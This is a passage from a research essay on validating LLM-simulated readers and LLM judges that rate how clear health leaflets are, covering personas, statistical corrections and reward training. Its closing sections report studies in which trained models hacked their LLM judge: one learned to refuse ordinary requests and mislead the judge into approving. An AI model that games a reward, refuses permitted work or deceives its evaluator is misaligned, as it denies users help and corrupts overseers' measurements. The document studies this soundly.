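| Average agreement between two students | 83% | 85% |
| Scott's pi | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three students agreed | 74% | 78% |
| Average rating | 3.87 | 4.64 |
| Dialogues rated 4 or 5 | 76% | 97% |

*Results from* Ask or Answer. *Scott's pi resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from all the raters' scores pooled together.*

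The agreement figures show that the students applied the rating guide in much the same way, but not that the simulated users resembled real ones. The ratings themselves are more relevant, and they suggest that most of the simulated users fitted their profiles, though about a quarter fitted only partly or poorly.

However, GPT-4o-mini's prompt described how each kind of user talks. Users with the lowest health literacy were to write in short everyday words and rely on stories, and those with the highest were to mention study design and the quality of sources. The students then looked for signs of the assigned level, so the check mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Hiding the profile and asking the students to guess it would be a harder test, but it would still measure whether the model meets an educated person's expectations.

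A model can meet those expectations while understanding everything. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a simulated patient with low health literacy might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol 50 mg". But the model's prompt contains the patient's full medical record, so the model has the drug's name even when it avoids using it. Similarly, o1 sounded like a struggling pupil while getting 99% of its sums right.

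Models trained to follow instructions may also display a profile more openly than people do. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave simulated travellers a list of private preferences. Real people expressed 0.9 preferences per message on average, while instruction-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6. One model replied to "how are you doing today?" by asking for outdoor seating. An annotator checking whether the profile comes through could easily reward such replies.

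A simulated reader can sound like someone with low health literacy and still rate leaflets differently from people who have it. Two simulated readers could talk in the same hesitant way but rate the same leaflet 2 and 5, and nothing in the conversation would show which rating was right. A model that wrote like a professor would still be a good simulated reader if its clarity ratings matched those of people with low health literacy.

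### Other ways to limit what the model knows

Using a weaker model is the easiest fix, but whether it performs like the intended reader is a matter of luck, because a model that is weak in general isn't weak in the same way as, say, a fourth-grader. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared 11 models with American pupils on 489 questions. Some weaker models happened to score near the average pupil, and telling a model to act as a pupil in a certain grade changed its score. But no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in both subjects and all three grades.

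Fine-tuning addresses this more directly by continuing a model's training on real people's answers. The simulated students in *SMART* (2025) need little more in their prompt than an ability level, because the model has learned from data how students at that level respond. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for multiple-choice tests. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on some of one learner's records and tests it on others, which shows whether it generalizes beyond its training examples. All three simulate students. A version for health texts would need many ratings from people with low health literacy, and more from other people to check the result, so it would require much of the data that simulation was supposed to replace.

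*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from the model itself, so that it behaves as if certain material had never been in its training data. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this for simulated beginners because prompting leaves the underlying ability intact. A model that had really lost the word "syncope" would not need a prompt telling it to act as if it didn't know the word. But traces may remain, which the invented twins could help to detect. Removing a word for every reader is also wrong if half of them know it.

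A second model could instead supervise the first. Kang and colleagues had a model without instruction training write several replies and an instruction-trained model choose one. Over three turns, the resulting pattern of conversational moves diverged less from that of real people (0.28) than the patterns from single models did (0.32 to 0.39). The researchers have only proposed a design for simulating what a person knows. The supervisor would estimate how likely the person is to know a fact, accept the reply with that probability, and otherwise ask for another reply that does not use the fact. The last step relies on telling a model to ignore something it knows, and that kind of instruction failed in the test with invented twins.

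There is better evidence for using an explicit list of what the reader knows. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks each topic into small ideas and records which ones depend on others. In a leaflet, for example, understanding "take a lower dose if your kidneys work poorly" might depend on knowing that "the kidneys clear this medicine from the blood". The simulated user starts at one of four levels for each idea: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well. A good explanation moves the user up one level, but not beyond what their grasp of the ideas it depends on allows, and too much new material at once slows progress. Fixed rules determine these changes, rather than the model playing the user.

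The researchers compared the simulator with 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants about maths problems and expert questions. Where people clearly favoured one assistant over another, the simulator favoured the same one in 27 of 37 comparisons for maths and 26 of 35 for expert questions. For beginners, it did so in 23 of 25 comparisons in total, which is encouraging because beginners are the group most like readers with little medical knowledge.

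The list may not account for all of *KnowSim*'s agreement with people. On the one measure that every simulator shared, *KnowSim* agreed with people in 77% of 22 comparisons. A prompt with a user profile and a fixed description of the user's knowledge agreed in 73%, which is one comparison fewer. *KnowSim* also assigns each user's starting knowledge by sampling a set proportion of ideas for their level, not by testing what a particular person knows.

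For a single leaflet, it may be worth trying a simpler fix, in which a program replaces terms the reader doesn't know with invented words before the model sees the text. If the leaflet says "morcope" instead of "syncope", the model cannot use what it knows about syncope. Tests of real readers would show how often to replace each term. If 40% of people with low health literacy don't know a term, the program would replace it in 40% of runs, so the ratings would vary partly with readers' knowledge. The model could still work out some replaced terms from the surrounding words, perhaps better than patients can, and the method would not help with words like "negative", which readers recognise but misunderstand.

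## Testing whether the persona improves on an ordinary judge

A persona is worth using only if it predicts the target readers' ratings better than a simpler method does. A researcher could spend months limiting what a simulated reader knows and still get ratings no closer to people's than those from a model asked only, "How clear is this leaflet, from 1 to 5?"

### Four methods, one set of raters

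Suppose a hospital wants to predict how clear people with low health literacy will find its leaflets. It has four options, from the cheapest to the most elaborate:

- a readability formula
- an LLM judge with no persona, which rates how clear the text is
- an LLM judge with a named audience, which rates how clear adults with low health literacy would find the text
- a full persona, which tells the model that it is such a reader

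The researcher compares all four methods with the same ratings from people with low health literacy. The three LLM methods should use the same model, scale and settings. Comparing the last two is the most informative, because both prompts can describe the readers in the same detail, but only one tells the model to respond as one of them.

The researcher has to convert a formula's score into a rating, and can do this by fitting a straight line on half the texts and testing it on the other half. The LLM ratings need the same adjustment. Otherwise, a persona that lowers every rating by half a point may seem to simulate readers better than the ordinary judge, even though subtracting half a point from the judge's ratings would have worked just as well. Harsh ratings alone are not a reason to reject a persona. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats persona ratings as informative but biased,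 and combines them with some human ratings to correct the bias.

Detecting a small gain takes many texts. Suppose the ordinary judge's ratings correlate with people's at 0.56 and the persona's at 0.62, and the two sets of model ratings correlate with each other at 0.9. With 60 texts, the persona's gain of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.09. About 140 texts would be needed to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

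No published study appears to have compared all four methods with readers whose low health literacy had been measured. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected some of the data needed for such a comparison. Fifty people without medical training answered questions about their health literacy, then each rated six summaries of health research and took a comprehension test on them. But the expert-written summaries were drawn from a pool of 119 texts and received only 150 ratings in total, so a typical text had one or two readers. All the participants also answered the numeracy question correctly, which suggests that few had low health literacy. For now, the evidence on each step from formula to persona comes from separate studies.

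### Formulas and ordinary judges

LLM judges predict people's ratings better than readability formulas do. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared both with human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how easy 60 plain-language summaries of ten scientific papers were to read. The summaries, some by experts and some by GPT-3, came with their ratings from *Know Your Audience*.

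| Method | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall (unfamiliar words and sentence length) | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau (letters per word and sentence length) | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 0.16 |
| Four other formulas | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Five LLM judges | 0.45 to 0.56 |

*Results from Cachola and colleagues.*

Flesch-Kincaid, which converts sentence length and syllable counts into an American school grade, is the most popular measure in research on plain-language summaries but one of the worst here. It gave a tenth-grade score to an abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid, partly because abbreviations such as GCDC count as short words. It gave a postgraduate score to a children's summary about generating electricity from artificial leaves.

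The best judge, Llama 3.3 70B, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.71, so the size of its lead over the best formula is uncertain. Cachola and colleagues also tried three prompts and reported the one that did best on these same summaries, which makes the judges look slightly better than they are. That prompt tells the model to assume an adult reader and defines a 5 as readable to the general population, so it falls somewhere between a prompt with no persona and one that names a specific audience.

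Readability formulas can favour the text that readers understand less well. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, had 150 people read medical research summaries written by humans and by a language model. Three formulas scored the model's summaries as easier, but readers rated the two kinds about equally and answered more questions correctly after reading the human ones. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of research on simplified leaflets, found only four studies that compared readability scores with experts' judgements of understandability. In those four, readability scores improved in 20 of 21 cases, but experts judged the result understandable in only 4 of 13.

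In the study by Guo and colleagues, QAEval, an automatic measure based on question answering, predicted comprehension about as well as readers' own ratings of simplicity did. The other nine automatic measures did not reach statistical significance. For this analysis, the researchers excluded the slowest and fastest quarters of responses to remove careless ones. A study of low health literacy should avoid that rule, since the slowest quarter probably includes many readers with low health literacy.

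### Why people call a text readable

Readability formulas fail partly because people judge more than words and sentences. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons people gave for rating 90 GPT-4 explanations as elementary school, high school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason. People often justified the elementary label by pointing to examples and analogies, which a syllable count can't identify. They often justified the two higher labels by saying where the topic belongs in the curriculum.

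The researchers then compared 23 measures on five sets of texts. Their three LLM judges, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, came closest to the human labels overall.

| Texts | Word count | Best formula or simple count | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Literary and factual extracts | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43–0.53 |
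| Explanations by people | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| School science lessons | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.52–0.61 |

*Size of Kendall's correlation with the human labels, ignoring its sign, from Belem and colleagues.*

The measures respond to different things. Two of the judges sorted texts into school levels and were sensitive to scientific terms and complex sentences. The third scored texts from 0 to 100 and gave lower scores for numbers and names, including "The Barber of Seville". A smaller trained model that estimates how much expertise a text requires also did well (0.40 to 0.67), but a related model trained to rate readability was nearly useless. Belem and colleagues suggest that the readability model responds to clear, grammatical writing, which nearly all these texts have. A simple count of difficult words did better on average than any formula.

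These results are less independent of the previous study than they appear, because the summaries of scientific papers again come from *Know Your Audience*. Also, the labels for those summaries and the science lessons are the levels the writers intended, not readers' ratings.

More recent judges still don't match people's ratings, at least on related qualities. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5 with experts on 320 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. The rubric may partly explain the low fluency agreement, since it required summaries to have no formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. A persona added to that prompt might have seemed to improve the ratings only because it led the model to give less weight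 to the missing capitals.

### Recognising a reading level

Naming an audience helps only if the model can tell which texts suit that audience. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to sort answers to health questions into elementary, middle school, high school and college levels. The models did best on middle school texts, moderately well on elementary texts, and very badly on high school and college texts, which they tended to place at too low a level.

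However, the "correct" levels came from Flesch-Kincaid, which poorly matched people's ratings of the plain-language summaries. A model's rating may be right even when it differs from the formula's, because a long sentence of ordinary words can be easy to read.

Another test in the same study is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o rewrote health questions to require more medical knowledge, and the four models judged how much each version required. All of them were poor at recognising the most demanding versions. The labels show how much knowledge each version was meant to require, not how much readers found it required, but the result is consistent with knowledge leakage.

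When Qiu and colleagues asked models to write at set levels of difficulty, the texts became harder as the requested level rose, but they fell well short of the higher targets. Models may therefore be more reliable at ranking two leaflets by difficulty than at identifying which one suits a particular reader.

### How much a description of the reader can add

A persona can improve predictions only to the extent that different kinds of reader give different ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured this for ten sets of ratings, mostly of social media posts for qualities such as toxicity. The raters' recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and sometimes attitudes, explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the texts explained 20% to 73%.

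Adding those characteristics to the prompt helped GPT-4 on only one of four tasks, detecting irony, where the variation it explained rose from 3% to 5%. On the other three tasks, the variation explained fell by one to four percentage points. Llama-2-70b improved from 17% to 40% on one task, but GPT-4 explained 56% on that task without a persona. These models are now old, but the ceiling set by the human ratings does not depend on the model, and a researcher can estimate it before writing any prompts.

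Hu and Collier used a regression in which a characteristic raises or lowers a person's ratings of all texts equally. Health literacy probably matters more for dense texts, so a health researcher should add a term for that:

rating = text average + *a* × literacy + *b* × literacy × density

Here *a* is the general effect of literacy and *b* is the extra effect on dense texts. If both are close to zero in the human ratings, the literacy groups agree and a literacy persona has little to predict. If only *a* is large, a fixed correction for each group is enough. A persona is most useful when *b* is large.

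*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* describes a small study in which 21 people without medical training gave original reports an average of 1.5 for understandability, and three simplified versions averages between 4.1 and 4.4. Across all the reports, people with degrees gave an average readability rating of 3.70 and people without gave 3.33, a difference that could be due to chance. If everyone rated equally many of each version, the differences between versions account for about 40 times as much variation as the difference between the two groups. A judge that knew nothing about the readers could therefore do very well on such texts. But the three simplified versions differ by at most 0.3 points, less than the two groups do, so knowing the reader could matter more when a hospital is choosing between drafts that are all fairly good.

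### Judges with and without a persona

The most direct test of adding a persona to a judge comes from research on search engines. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how relevant documents were to a query, first with a standard prompt and again with a description of the assessor placed before it. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how well each set of ratings agreed with human ratings.

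Across 96 combinations of model, persona and dataset, the largest gain in kappa was 0.039. GPT-4o got worse with every persona on both datasets, by 0.04 to 0.12. The smallest Llama model also got worse every time.

The largest gain came from a persona that the researchers had chosen to be unlike the query. For a question about school testing, one such persona was a designer of nightclub interiors. An improvement after adding a persona therefore does not show that the model used what the persona describes. To test this, the comparison needs a fifth method, an equally detailed persona with no bearing on reading, such as a keen gardener with two brothers. If the gardener persona predicts low-literacy ratings as well as the low-literacy persona does, the description of literacy has contributed nothing.

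The personas in that study were kinds of assessor, not levels of literacy, and the models date from 2024. Studies of newer models mostly examine whether a judge can predict what one particular user wants:

- *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gave four judges the same context that the users had, including research papers and earlier choices, plus six examples. The judges predicted whether a user would like an output no better than a program that always gave the more common answer.
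- *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that every judge rated personalised answers more highly than people did. The best judge's Spearman correlation with people was about 0.37.
- In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges with personas agreed with people on ordinary prompts (kappa 0.78) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.80). On a small set of personalised prompts, both kappas fell to around zero or below, while the judges still agreed with one another perfectly.

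These results may understate how well simulated readers would do, because predicting one person's taste is harder than predicting a group's average, where individual quirks partly cancel out. Still, the judges' perfect agreement with one another is another reason to check a persona against people rather than other models.

Showing the model examples of a group's ratings may work better than describing the group. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the model a particular person's earlier judgements and reasoning, and compares the result with a judge that has neither. To simulate readers with low health literacy, a researcher could include in the prompt five leaflets and the average ratings that such readers gave them. This takes almost no extra work if the researcher has already collected human ratings, as long as those leaflets are left out of the final test.

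### Biases that a persona can inherit

An LLM judge may respond to features that have little to do with clarity, and a persona can strengthen or reverse that response. To check for this, the researcher changes one feature of a text and compares how much the change shifts people's ratings, the model's ratings with the persona, and the model's ratings without it.

LLM judges often favour longer answers, perhaps because they seem thorough. A low-literacy persona might instead mark down anything long. Either bias would distort the rating of a leaflet that is longer because it explains what a biopsy is. When Cachola and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rate texts for experts, it gave one-sentence summaries of computer science papers an average of 1.86 out of 5 and full abstracts 1.31. The summaries scored about half a point higher, but their average was still low, so the model was not simply rewarding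 brevity.

The test texts can also hide a length bias in the judge. In the GPT-4 explanations that Belem and colleagues studied, word count alone tracked people's labels almost as well as the LLM judges did, so a judge that only measured length would have looked competent. Researchers can check for this bias by testing each leaflet in three versions: the original, a padded one, and one that explains the difficult terms and is as long as the padded one.

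**Own style.** A hospital may use the same model to write a leaflet and to play its reader, who will then find the phrasing reassuringly familiar. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 rate the empathy of each other's explanations of a diagnosis as well as their own. GPT-4o favoured its own explanations when rating emotional warmth, while Claude marked its own down. GPT-4o also rated its own explanations significantly higher than four human raters did, and Claude's ratings of the same texts did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters belonged to the research team, and empathy is not clarity, but the design is easy to copy. If models A and B each write some leaflets and rate all of them, the researcher calculates

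(A's rating of A − A's rating of B) − (B's rating of A − B's rating of B)

Suppose model A rates its own leaflets 4.4 and model B's 4.0, while B rates A's leaflets 4.1 and its own 4.2. Subtracting the rating of B's leaflets from the rating of A's gives 0.4 for model A and −0.1 for model B, a difference of 0.5. The subtraction removes each model's general harshness, so the 0.5 reflects a disagreement about whose leaflets are better. Human ratings of both sets are needed to show which model is biased.

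One test is whether a simulated reader prefers a confident tone more strongly than real readers do, using pairs of sentences that differ only in how certain they sound. "This medicine is safe" is easier to read than "This medicine is safe for most people, but tell us if you have kidney disease", and real readers may prefer it too. But a simulated reader that strongly prefers it would encourage writers to remove the warning. No published study appears to have run this test on simulated readers. The nearest evidence is in *APM* (2026), where a model wrote as if it knew the user well, although it had no information about them. This raised the scores from another model, gpt-oss-120b, so tone alone can affect a judge.

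When a prompt contains two leaflets, the judge may favour whichever comes first or second. Mohtadi and colleagues single out this effect in their review of earlier work, and also mention threshold priming, in which documents the model has already judged affect its later ratings. If the simple version always comes first, a preference for the first position looks the same as a low-literacy reader's preference for simple text. The researcher should run every pair in both orders and report how often the preference changes. Rating each text in a separate conversation avoids the problem, but makes it harder to distinguish two drafts when the model gives nearly everything a 4.

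### When to keep the persona

The invented results below are for 200 new texts and a panel of people with low health literacy.

| Method | Correlation with people | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Judge, no persona | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Judge, unrelated persona | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Judge, named audience | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Low-literacy persona | 0.64 | 0.55 |

*Invented results. Errors are in points on a scale from 1 to 5.*

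The fourth row shows that nearly all the gain between the second row and the last comes from telling the model who the readers are, and hardly any from having it play one. A study that compared only those two rows would report that the persona works. This researcher should drop the persona and keep the named audience, because that prompt is simpler and doesn't instruct the model to ignore vocabulary it has learned.

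The persona would be worth keeping if it had reached 0.75 and kept its lead on dense texts and with a second paraphrase of the description. If the ordinary judge had also reached 0.63, even naming the audience would be unnecessary.

A persona that ties on this table may still be useful for finding leaflets that readers of different health literacy would rate differently. An ordinary judge gives each leaflet one rating, so it cannot show which leaflets are clear to people with high health literacy but confusing to everyone else. To test whether the personas can show this, the researcher subtracts the low-literacy persona's rating of each leaflet from the high-literacy persona's, using the same rubric for both, and correlates these differences with the differences between the human groups' ratings. The researcher should run the same test on the named-audience judge, naming each audience in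 turn. If neither method's differences correlate with the human ones, the hospital can still use the ordinary judge to rate general clarity, but it will have to ask people which leaflets are clear only to some readers.

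## Deciding what the ratings may be used for

A simulated reader can be good enough for one use and harmful in another. If it wrongly rates a leaflet as unclear, a nurse may lose ten minutes rereading it. If the same error is part of the reward used to train a language model, it can affect everything that model writes afterwards. Researchers therefore need to show closer agreement with people's ratings before they use simulated ratings with less human review.

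### Flagging passages for review

The least demanding use is to point staff to leaflets or passages that readers with low health literacy may find hard. A person then decides what to change, so the exact scores matter little.

Suppose people with low health literacy rate 200 leaflets and find 30 of them unclear. The simulated reader flags 50 leaflets, including 24 of those 30, so it finds 80% of the unclear leaflets and about half of its flags are correct. Staff who read only the flagged leaflets skip three-quarters of the set and miss six unclear leaflets. Raw agreement would be a poor guide here, because the model's ratings match people's on 84% of the leaflets, but flagging nothing would match on 85%. With only 30 unclear leaflets, the 95% interval for the 80% runs from about 63% to 90%.

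The six missed leaflets are the main danger, because staff may start to treat unflagged leaflets as approved. The hospital can guard against this by occasionally giving readers a random sample of the unflagged leaflets. If readers find all 40 leaflets in a sample clear, up to about 7% of the unflagged leaflets could still be unclear. For flagged passages, the researcher can ask readers to underline anything they would want explained, then count how many of those phrases the model also picked out.

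Ma and colleagues recommend simulated readers for this kind of screening, but say researchers should validate them for each subgroup. A model that gives nearly everything a 4 will flag nothing, and one whose ratings are too low, as Sonnet 4.5's were for people without a degree, will flag too much.

### Choosing between drafts

An overall correlation with people's ratings does not show that a model can detect the smaller differences between drafts of the same leaflet. Leaflets on chemotherapy are probably harder to understand than leaflets on handwashing, whoever writes them. If a model's ratings reflected only this difference in topic, they would correlate with people's ratings across a mixed set of leaflets, but they could not be used to choose the better of two leaflets on chemotherapy.

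Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 requests to chatbots, each with four answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation among answers to the same request was only 0.27. To find out how much the scores helped in choosing an answer, Landesberg calculated

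share of possible gain = (chosen − random) ÷ (best − random)

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers, of random answers or of the best answers. GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the possible gain. They picked out the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly in a separate test, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers. Still, if a simulated reader gives two drafts a 4, it is worth asking it which one is clearer, showing the drafts in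 both orders.

Before relying on the model's choices, a researcher needs people's preferences for a reasonable number of pairs of drafts, with each pair on the same topic. If the model picks the draft people prefer in 42 of 60 pairs, the agreement rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Without this test, the hospital may mistake choices that are random, or based on length or tone, for its readers' preferences.

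### Estimating how a population would rate a set of texts

A health authority may want to know the average clarity rating that adults with low health literacy would give the 1,000 leaflets on its website. To estimate that average, the model has to get the level of the ratings right as well as their order, or people have to correct it.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the correction with a small human sample. The model rates all *N* texts, people rate a random *n* of them, and the researcher subtracts the average difference:

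corrected mean = model's mean on all *N* texts − average of (model's rating − human rating) on the *n* texts

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, this kind of estimate is right on average however biased the model is. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of the remaining error, is about √(*s*ₘ² ÷ *N* + *s*_d² ÷ *n*), where *s*ₘ is the standard deviation of the model's ratings and *s*_d is that of the differences.

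In an invented example, the model's ratings of the 1,000 leaflets average 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6. People rate a random 60 of the leaflets, and their ratings average 0.4 points lower than the model's ratings of the same leaflets. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected mean is therefore 3.5, with a standard error of √(0.36 ÷ 1,000 + 0.64 ÷ 60), or about 0.105. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 60 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.9 ÷ √60, or about 0.116. Without the model, the authority would need about 73 human ratings to reach 0.105, which is 13 more than it needed with the model.

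The saving is small because these figures imply a correlation of only 0.49 between the model's ratings and people's. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.06, the same as with about 220 human ratings. If it were below about 0.35, the corrected mean would be less precise than the mean of the 60 human ratings alone.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the model's ratings a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, in large samples, PPI++ detects differences at least as well as using the human ratings alone. The paper also cites evidence that prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few human ratings, and sets a minimum of 15 human-rated items for its software.

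Yes-or-no judgements can save even less. Suppose the model calls 20% of the leaflets unclear, both overall and in a random sample of 100, while people call 30% of the sample unclear. If the model and people agree on 80% of the sample, the corrected estimate is 30% with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The 100 human judgements alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the model adds almost no precision.

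The correction is valid only if the human-rated leaflets are a random sample and the raters come from the population that the authority wants to know about. Each literacy level needs its own sample, because the model's ratings may be too high for one group and too low for another. If only a few people rate all 60 leaflets, the standard error does not account for the possibility that those people are unusually strict. The correction applies only to the average, so subtracting 0.4 from every leaflet's rating would not show which leaflets the model had rated wrongly.

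### Replacing human raters

A researcher who wants to stop collecting human ratings can use the replacement tests by Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues. The test by Omar and colleagues gave sensible results on photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But passing depends heavily on the task. With the standard prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion, which is probably closer to correcting misinformation.

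Clarity ratings have no known correct answers, so the panel of human raters sets the standard. Its members should have the literacy level being simulated. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts where possible, which makes sense when researchers want the most authoritative answer, but a panel of doctors would only show whether the model rates texts as doctors do. The panel also shouldn't mix literacy levels, because in simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed.

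The raters also have to agree enough to provide a standard. A mediocre model may pass against careless raters, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the people agree with each other. Their test allows the model to do somewhat worse than a person because it costs less to use. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, or less if the raters agree poorly. Suppose a person is at least as close to the rest of the panel as the model on 80% of texts, and the model is at least as close as the person on 70%. The model could pass with an allowance of 0.2, because it would have to do significantly better than 60%, but it would fail with 0.1, because it would have to do significantly better than 70%.

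The choice of allowance can decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Readers with low health literacy are expensive to recruit, which is a reason to use 0.2, but they may disagree with each other as much as crowd workers do, which is a reason to use 0.1. The smaller allowance is safer, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

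A model can also match people's ratings well because nearly every text gets the same score. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B, a small model, beat all the others on consistency because its scores were similarly lopsided, but its correlation with people across the whole dataset was only 0.12. A simulated reader that gives nearly every text a 4 could pass for the same reason if people also give nearly every text a 4.

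Finally, neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the people. If both mistake a "negative" test result for bad news, they will agree.

Neither comparison worked through earlier had enough data for a reliable replacement test. Song and colleagues had two raters at each literacy level, but the test by Omar and colleagues needs at least three ratings of each text, and Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people for their test. Ma and colleagues had many raters but only four summaries.

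### Training a model on the ratings

Using the ratings for training needs the strongest evidence because the texts change in response to them. Song and colleagues used simulated readers at three stages. Their system kept a source text as evidence only if the simulated reader rated it 3 or more and its Flesch score was in the target range. During training, the simulated rating made up half of the reward. Afterwards, they used the same model's ratings to measure user preference.

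Errors in the first stage are hard to notice. If the simulated low-literacy reader gave a 2 to every page that mentioned side effects, the filter would remove those pages and the corrections would leave side effects out, which might make them seem clearer. Using the filter therefore requires evidence that the model and people agree about which source texts deserve at least a 3, but Song and colleagues compared the model with people only on finished corrections.

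The reward was

reward = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × simulated preference

and the readability part was

σ((*F* − *L*) ÷ *s*) − σ((*F* − *R*) ÷ *s*), with σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *F* is the Flesch score, *L* and *R* are the ends of the target range, and *s* controls how sharply the reward falls at the edges. For low-literacy readers the range is 80 to 100. If *s* is 2, a text that scores 90 gets 0.99 for readability, one that scores 80 gets 0.50, and one that scores 70 gets 0.01.

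The preference rating and the Flesch score can affect the reward by different amounts even when they are weighted equally. If the preference rating is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, each point on the original scale adds 0.125 to the reward, while moving from well outside the Flesch range to the middle of it adds almost 0.5. If the simulated reader gave a 1 to a draft in the middle of the range and a 5 to a draft well outside it, the two drafts would get about the same reward.

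Training depends on how the four drafts for each claim compare with one another. If the simulated reader gives all four a 4, that half of the reward cancels out and only readability affects what the model learns. GPT-4o-mini gave a 4 to nearly all the larger Llama model's test corrections, both when that model had instructions alone and after it was trained, so the ratings may have had little influence on what it learned.

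Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that ties mattered when they trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. Their LLM judges gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10, and the ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. With the stronger judge, training on ratings gave better results in seven of eight comparisons, even though its ratings were less accurate than its verdicts. Most gains were small, and other language models supplied both the correct verdicts and the final scores. Still, the result suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not fully predict how useful it is for training.

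The agreement that Song and colleagues report has a similar limitation. Their raters saw only one correction of each claim at each literacy level, so the figures show whether the model could tell a good correction of one claim from a poor correction of another. But the training depended on distinguishing four corrections of the same claim, and Landesberg's results show that a model can be much worse at this.

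### Why the rater that supplies the reward cannot judge the result

Ratings contain errors, so the highest-rated drafts tend to be ones that the rater overrated. Suppose drafts differ in true clarity with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the rater's errors are independent and also have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-rated of four drafts will be rated 0.73 points above the mean, but its true clarity will be only 0.36 points above the mean. Anyone who uses the same ratings to measure the improvement will overestimate it by a factor of two. Training a model on the ratings repeats this selection thousands of times, and the model can learn to produce text with features that the rater consistently overrates.

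Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this in an experiment on general requests to chatbots. They treated one large model as the standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to reward other models. Most of the rewarded models eventually got the highest possible score from the judge used in training, while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, the kind Song and colleagues relied on, did not prevent it either. One of the judges that failed had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 with the large model, so high agreement was not enough to prevent the problem.

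Liu and colleagues read the output of one model and found that it refused ordinary requests and misled the large model into approving. It had been rewarded by a judge that reasoned before scoring. Such judges had seemed to work better because the models they rewarded also got high scores from the large model. The model that refused requests also did well on a separate benchmark with a third model as judge. A second language model may therefore fail to expose the problem, while a person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would notice immediately. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns that models can easily learn to exploit LLM judges of maths answers.

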